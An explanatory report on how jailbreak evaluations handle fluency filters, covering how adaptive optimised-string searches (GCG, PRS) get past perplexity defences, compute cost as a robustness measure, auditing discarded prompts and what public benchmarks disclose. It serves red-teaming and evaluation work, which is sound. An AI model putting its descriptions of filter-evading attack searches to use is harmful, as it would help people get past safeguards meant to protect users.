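PRS's high success rate is not all due to its optimised string. Its prompts also contain the template, and the comparison doesn't include the template alone. GCG adds only a string to the plain request, so its results are better evidence about optimised strings. GCG's results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Filtering the old prompts nearly eliminated its successes, and a new search recovered most of them.

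The prompts that passed would still read as gibberish to a person. For PRS against Llama 2 7B, the new search reduced the median word-pair perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the cut-off. Median windowed perplexity, measured with Llama 2 itself, fell from 784,487 to 56,338, more than ten times the cut-off of 5,000 that Boreiko and colleagues use for that measure. The result shows that an attacker can meet the word-pair cut-off, but a team that cares about readability would have to repeat the search with a score that measures it better.

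Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) found the same gap between old and new attacks in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They trained three models never to write the word "purple". A perplexity defence held against every old optimised string, but only 0% to 24.2% of the time once they adapted the attack to the defence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a windowed perplexity filter on Vicuna 7B, with the threshold set to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried a reused optimised string, and that attack's success rate fell from 32% to zero. It blocked none of the 100 prompts from a search that combines ready-made fluent sentences. That search succeeded 72% of the time with the filter and 74% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Because these prompts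 were fluent from the start, the experiment shows what happens when an attacker switches methods, whereas Boreiko and colleagues tested an attacker who keeps the same method and obeys the fluency limit.

The problem extends beyond perplexity filters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, success was as low as 1% with a standard set of stored attacks and above 95% with a new search.

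### A tighter cut-off

The fluency limit lowered PRS's average success by about six points before rounding. Three quarters of that drop came from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, which lost between 14 and 19 points each. The other seven models each lost five points or fewer.

A stricter limit had a much larger effect on Llama 2 7B. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the cut-off so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on the first 50 requests, compared with 62% at the usual cut-off. They accept that rejecting 5% of ordinary text may be too much in practice, and they suspect that a better search would succeed more often under the strict limit.

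Boreiko and colleagues sent the prompts found on Llama 2 to six larger models, including GPT-4o, and the attack success rate stayed high on most of them at every perplexity cut-off. Prompts that had met the strict limit still worked on those models, which seems to be a reason against limiting perplexity, although the researchers take the result as a reason for providers to do so.

### Is a higher cost a kind of robustness?

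Boreiko and colleagues also compared their word-pair limit with two limits based on perplexity under Llama 2 itself. They ran PRS on the same 50 requests and counted floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The last column converts these counts into time on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Limit on the search | Success (%) | Median operations per request | Approximate time |
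|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes |
| Word-pair perplexity | 62 | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| Llama 2 perplexity, windowed | 62 | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |
| Llama 2 perplexity, whole prompt | 62 | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |

The last two rows describe the same prompts. Every prompt found under the windowed limit also passed the whole-prompt limit, so Boreiko and colleagues did not run another search. The Llama 2 limits take more computation because the program has to run a language model on each candidate.

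One reading is that the limits work, since attack success fell by 28 points and the attacker needed 1.5 to 7 times as much computation. Real attackers have limited money and patience, so raising the cost of an attack should stop some of them. For this reason, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, uses cost as a measure of robustness. It estimates the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field. In July 2026 the estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard gives only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

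Boreiko and colleagues instead argue that, since success was the same under all the limits, the Llama 2 limits create a false sense of robustness because successful attacks take too much computation for a tester to find. For example, a team might stop every search at 10¹⁷ operations, which is above the median for the word-pair limit and below the median for the Llama 2 limits. It would stop many more searches early under the Llama 2 limits and report a lower success rate. The team might then conclude that those limits make the model safer, even though an attacker willing to wait another half an hour would succeed just as often as under the word-pair limit.

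The equal success rates are weaker evidence than they look, because each is 31 out of 50, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and the searches followed different rules. Boreiko and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps under the word-pair limit and 10,000 under the Llama 2 limit, where they also let the search stop sooner. Under the same rules, the search with the Llama 2 limit might have succeeded more often, used more compute, or both.

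Still, the absolute search time favours the sceptical reading, because thirty-nine minutes on one processor will not stop anyone who can run the search at all. Nasr and colleagues would not credit a defence with real security even if breaking it took a cluster of graphics processors 24 hours. Some attackers also need no search of their own. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero operations, and that methods such as PRS already rely on templates and strings that someone else has worked out.

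The resources needed to find a successful attack are a fair measure of robustness against a limited attacker, as long as the team states the attacker's budget and counts only what that attacker would need. This measure is little help in assessing the worst failure. For either purpose, a success rate without a stated budget is hard to interpret, because the reader can't tell whether the search ran out of attacks or time.

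### Evidence on newer models

The ten models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. Alotaibi and Ahmed published their paper in August 2026 but tested even older models. More recent systems have stronger safety training and often several layers of filters, so the 82% can't be applied to them.

Optimised strings still work on at least some newer open models. *Claudini* (2026) tests GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote the search programs and kept the versions that performed best. Each program optimised a 30-token string on one harmful request, and *Claudini* measured how often the same string made the model classify 40 other harmful requests as safe. The best of 33 existing programs succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best new one reached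 80% using the same 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 50 minutes at the speed assumed above. An estimate of the compute an attack needs, if based on today's programs, can therefore go out of date quickly. *Claudini* argues that automated search of this kind should be the minimum test for any defence.

There is less evidence about the leading closed models. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known techniques, some of which involved encodings. They left out every method that revises a prompt in response to the target, including GCG, because these are often more complex and expensive. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well against a large fixed collection, which is impressive given how badly two competitors did. But the result doesn't show what a search aimed at either model would find.

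None of this work combines optimised strings, a fluency limit and a current frontier model. *Claudini* imposed no fluency limit, and nobody can run a gradient search directly on a model whose weights are secret. Nasr and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks remain unreliable even with full access, and generally recommend searches that work directly on text. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, with or without a fluency limit.

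### Running the search again

A team that wants to know what an attacker could find under its fluency limit can repeat the search as follows.

1. Fix the fluency limit before the search begins. The program should apply it to the whole prompt, with the same code as the real filter.
2. Choose the requests at random and run the search without the limit. If it rarely succeeds even then, the program is too weak, or the model too robust, for the comparison to reveal much about fluency.
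3. Run the search again under the limit with the same total budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed started their filtered searches from prompts that the unfiltered search had already found, which is realistic for an attacker but gave the filtered searches extra computation.
4. Score the final prompts again as plain text. A program that works on tokens may produce a sequence that splits into different tokens when someone types it in, and its perplexity will then change.
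5. Use at least two kinds of search, including one that starts from fluent text. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a safety classifier held one search to a success rate of 3%, but another method succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget.
6. Repeat each search with at least three random seeds. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search repeatedly against an unprotected model, the sets of requests it broke had an average correlation of only 0.62. A request that survives one run may fail in the next.
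7. Record separately the requests for which the search found no prompt within the limit, and those for which it found prompts that passed but failed. The limit itself blocked the attack only in the first case. The team should also set aside responses that the judge refused to score. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have understated success by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards if they had counted these as failures.
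8. Plot the success rate against the computation spent, with and without the limit. If the limited search catches up as the budget grows, the limit has mostly added cost. If its curve levels off well below the other, the limit is probably ruling out attacks, at least for that program.

The team can work out the largest possible computing bill in advance. With *n* requests, *s* seeds and a cap of *B* operations per search, running one method with and without the limit takes at most

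$$C=2\,n\,s\,B$$

The cap should be several times the median number of operations that a successful search uses in a small trial. For PRS under the Llama 2 limit, 10¹⁸ operations would be about four times the median that Boreiko and colleagues report. With 100 requests and three seeds, the total is 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take 69 days on one processor at 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about nine days on eight. The actual total should be lower because successful searches stop early.

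If that takes too much computation, testing fewer requests is better than lowering the cap. A smaller sample widens the margin of error, which readers can see, whereas a low cap reduces the measured success rate in a way the result doesn't show. The smaller sample should still be random. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares stored attacks on 420 cases with new searches on 40, to save computation. Some defences with low attack success rates on the stored attacks reached 50% under the new searches, but the 40 cases came from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

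## Auditing the discarded prompts and reporting the result

A team that deletes the prompts its filter rejects can't find out later what it lost. In the worked example, the filter rejected 195 of 1,000 prompts, and those 195 accounted for 62 of the model's 105 failures. A team that keeps the rejected prompts can audit them to find out how many failures the filter removed and how serious they were.

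### What to do with the discard set

1. **Keep every prompt exactly as it arrived.** Some attacks depend on invisible characters or odd spacing, so cleaning the text can destroy them. The file will contain working attacks, so the team should restrict access to it.
2. **Record the rule and the score that removed each prompt.** The log also needs the cut-off, the version of the scoring model, and the prompt's language, form and underlying request. If the team uses several filters, it should score every prompt with all of them. Otherwise the log will attribute each removal to whichever filter ran first.
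3. **Run the discards on the model.** The system prompt, settings and judge should match those for the kept prompts. If the model's replies vary, one run may not be enough. A prompt that draws a severe response 30% of the time has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five runs.
4. **Review the responses by severity.** A mildly rude reply and a usable weapon design both count as one success, so the number of successes can't show how much harm the discards could do.
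5. **Restore prompts by group, never by result.** If the filter wrongly removed French prompts, all the French prompts should go back. Restoring only the 62 successful discards would give an attack success rate of 105/867, or 12.1%, when the rate for the full set is 10.5%.

A team could borrow the scale from Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public test of 1,000 human-written prompts, for the severity review. Reviewers grade each response as not harmful, low harm or high harm, and the leaderboard ranks models by high-harm responses alone. Three specialists must agree before a response counts as high harm. This suits a public ranking, where a false accusation matters, but is too strict for an audit. If each specialist recognises a severe failure 90% of the time and they vote independently, all three will do so only 73% of the time. In an audit, one vote should be enough to send a response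 for closer review.

### How many discards to read

If the team reads a random 50 of the 195 discarded prompts along with the model's responses, it should find about 16 successful attacks (50 × 62/195), and usually between 10 and 22. If it finds 16, it can estimate that the attack success rate before filtering was between about 8% and 13%, which is precise enough to show that the 5.3% measured on the kept prompts is too low for the full set.

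A random sample is much worse at finding rare failures. If only two discards produce severe failures, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1-\frac{145}{195}\times\frac{144}{194}\approx 0.45$$

The first fraction is the chance that one severe prompt is among the 145 unread discards, and the second is the chance that the other is too, given that the first is. The audit would therefore miss both more often than not, and the team would have to read about 150 discards for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample with no severe failures is also weak evidence that the discards contain none. If nine of the 195 discards produced severe failures, a random 50 would still miss all of them about 6.5% of the time.

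The team can improve its chances if it sorts the discards by what they ask for. It should do this before anyone sees the responses, using the decoded or translated copies. Say 30 of the discards ask for help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and the other 165 ask for something less dangerous. The team then reads all 30 and a random 20 of the rest.

Running all 195 discards on the model helps even more, because reviewers can then concentrate on the 62 responses that the judge marked as successful. The table assumes that the judge marked both severe failures as successes.

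| What the reviewers read | Responses read | Chance of finding at least one of the two severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the discards | 50 | 45% |
| All 30 grave requests and 20 others, if either severe failure is among the 30 | 50 | 100% |
| The same, if both severe failures are among the other 165 | 50 | 23% |
| A random sample of the 62 successes | 50 | 97% |
| All 62 successes | 62 | 100% |

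Sorting by request works badly if the team misjudges which requests are dangerous, as the 23% shows. Reading only the successes can leave out severe failures that the judge missed, which is a real risk with encoded replies. A sound compromise is to read every success, every response to a grave request, and a random sample of the rest. With only 195 discards, though, reading everything is simpler and would take one person six and a half hours at two minutes per response.

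Sampling matters more for large discard sets, such as the 137,110 texts that the toxicity check removed in *TaeBench*. If the team samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results:

$$\hat S=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{s_h}{n_h}$$

Here *Nₕ* is the number of discards in group *h*, *nₕ* the number that reviewers read, and *sₕ* the number of successes among those. Suppose the reviewers find 12 successes among the 30 grave requests and 6 among the 20 others. The estimate is 12 + 165 × 6/20, or 61.5, close to the true 62. Without weights, the estimate from 18 successes in 50 would be about 70.

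Timm and colleagues sampled in a similar way to check their automated judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard. They labelled 600 responses by hand. They drew 400 from two models that attacks often broke, balancing those the judge had marked as successes and as failures and spreading them over the harm domains. They drew the other 200 at random from two models that attacks rarely broke. The judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in the sample and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses.

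Those rates come from raw counts, so they depend on how many marked successes the sample contains. By calculation, about one in seven responses marked as failures was really a jailbreak, while nearly all the marked successes were correct. If the same share of each label were wrong in a full run where the judge marked 90% of attempts as failures, it would miss about 57% of the real jailbreaks. A team that audits its discards with a balanced sample should therefore weight the judge's error rates as well as the success rate.

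### What published evaluations disclose

The rules for selecting prompts can change a result substantially. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) built several benchmarks from one pool of attack prompts and tested them on the same ten models. Prompts chosen at random succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for prompts chosen because they had worked on four smaller models. The team used only attack methods that write interpretable prompts, partly because such prompts are easier to learn from. Unreadable prompts therefore never entered the pool, and there was no discard set to audit.

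The main public evaluations differ in what they accept and how much they disclose. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) presents version 0.7, which sets out a method and has no robustness results. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection to which anyone can submit attacks and defences.

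| Evaluation | Machine-optimised prompts | Encoded prompts | Prompts not in English | Screening and the share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 | Described but not generated | Included | Unclear | Starts from 1,200 of about 12,000 practice prompts |
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.7 | Assumes an attacker without access to the model's weights | In scope | Out of scope | Method only |
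| Scale AI | None, because people wrote every prompt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Removed duplicates and "clearly low quality" prompts; share not stated |
| JailbreakBench | Included | Accepted | Accepted | Accepts any prompt-based attack, with no limit on the length of added strings |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | Excludes searches against the target, such as GCG | Included | Included, as translations | Tests 1,000 random combinations out of more than 100 million, and 500 chosen by an expert |

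The language entry for AILuminate v0.5 is unclear. Goel and colleagues list translation and cross-language attacks among their attack generator's techniques, but MLCommons lists "English-only evaluation" among the benchmark's limitations. The harmful requests may have been in English and some of the attacks in other languages, but the documentation should make clear which languages were used.

Goel and colleagues give auditors a useful list of seven kinds of record, including a log of every prompt, response and attack configuration in the run. None of the seven covers prompts that the team dropped before the run, so an auditor could check every record on the list and still not learn that a filter had removed a tenth of the data.

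Version 0.7 comes closer to addressing this. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust only because the set of attacks has changed. They also require every prompt to belong to exactly one category of attack, which would make it easy to report how many prompts a filter removed from each. Version 1.0, released later in 2026, gives the size of its cuts, but its reviewers judged grammar alongside length and directness, so we can't tell from the totals how many prompts were removed for poor grammar.

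Scale AI discloses the least about its screening. "Clearly low quality" could refer to an empty prompt, a confused request or bad spelling. The person who selected the prompts had not written them and had seen no model's responses, so could not knowingly favour a model. Other teams should copy this safeguard. Still, the missing count of removed prompts matters because the best scores are so close. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that tops the ranking, had 8 violations in 1,000 prompts, and the next three models had 10, 13 and 14. If the screening had removed just six prompts on which only Gemini failed, restoring them would have dropped it to joint third. The order was already uncertain, because the published margins of error are at least eight violations either way.

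JailbreakBench discloses the most. Chao and colleagues publish the prompts, the responses and the judge's verdicts, so readers can apply their own fluency filter and see what changes. They tested a perplexity filter only as a defence, using prompts written for unprotected models, and it worked only against GCG. The records still leave out attempts that an attack program made and abandoned. For example, one sample record gives a count of 30 queries to the model but contains only one prompt.

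Timm and colleagues explain their exclusions well. They excluded GCG because it takes too much compute, not because its output is unreadable. They also apply at most one encoding or other transformation to each prompt, because models tend not to understand text that has gone through several. This limit is based on what the model can read, which matters more when testing a model than what a person can read. It may need revision as models improve, since a newer model may understand a chain of encodings that its predecessor could not.

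FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the team deliberately held some attacks back, but does not give their number or kind. The omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the tests found no universal jailbreak, because a reader can't tell whether the attacks held back resemble the ones that failed.

Some of this secrecy is justified. MLCommons doesn't publish its attack strings, Scale AI shares its breakdown of tactics only with model developers, and FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, developers and established researchers. Chao and colleagues published everything, arguing that most attack code was already public and that the prompts could help developers train safer models. A team that keeps its prompts secret can still publish counts, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a filter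 removed 40 of 60 Base64 prompts. The team can also publish a hash of the discard file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, so that an auditor who later gets access can check that the file is the original.

### A reporting template

The template below covers what a reader needs to interpret a filtered result. The entries are invented and use the figures from the worked example.

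| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often the model fails on attacks hidden in emails that the recipient may also read |
| Score | Highest perplexity of any ten-token window, with the scoring model and its version |
| Cut-off | The 99th percentile of scores for 2,000 readable prompts, fixed before any red-team prompt ran on the model |
| Share removed, by form | 95 of 100 noise-like prompts and 100 of 900 fluent ones; 195 of 1,000 overall |
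| Success before filtering | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) |
| Success after filtering | 43 of 805 (5.3%) |
| Audit of the discards | Ran and read all 195; 62 successes, 2 of them severe |
| Same filter in the deployed system? | No |

Each entry should include counts as well as percentages so that readers can recalculate the rates. A team with real data should also separate the "noise-like" group into encoded, misspelled, non-English and machine-optimised prompts.

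A reader can find a fault in the example from the template alone. A cut-off at the 99th percentile should remove about 1% of readable prompts, but this one removed 100 of the 900 fluent prompts, or 11%. The 2,000 reference prompts were evidently unlike the red-team prompts, perhaps because they were longer or contained fewer technical terms. The team should choose a better reference set and repeat the filtering before relying on the 5.3%.

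The deployed system has no fluency filter, so 10.5% is the rate that applies to it. The team should report and fix the two severe failures even if they fall outside the purpose in the first row.

### Questions for an incomplete report

Most published reports will lack some of these items. The reader can then put these questions to the team:

- What is the success rate supposed to estimate, and why does that require fluent prompts?
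- How many prompts of each form did the team collect, and how many did it remove?
- What exactly made a prompt "low quality", and would a typing error have been enough?
- Who chose the cut-off, and had that person seen any success rates?
- Did anyone run the discards on the model, and did a person read the responses?
- Do the rates before and after filtering come from the same responses and the same judge?
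- Does the product use this filter? If so, did the team search for new attacks that pass it?

Even if nobody ran the discarded prompts, readers can sometimes work out how much the filter could have changed the attack success rate. Suppose 43 of 805 kept prompts succeeded and the filter removed another 195. If none of the 195 would have succeeded, the rate for the full set is 43/1,000, or 4.3%. If all of them would have, it is 238/1,000, or 23.8%. The true rate must lie within this range, which readers can't calculate if the report leaves out the number removed.
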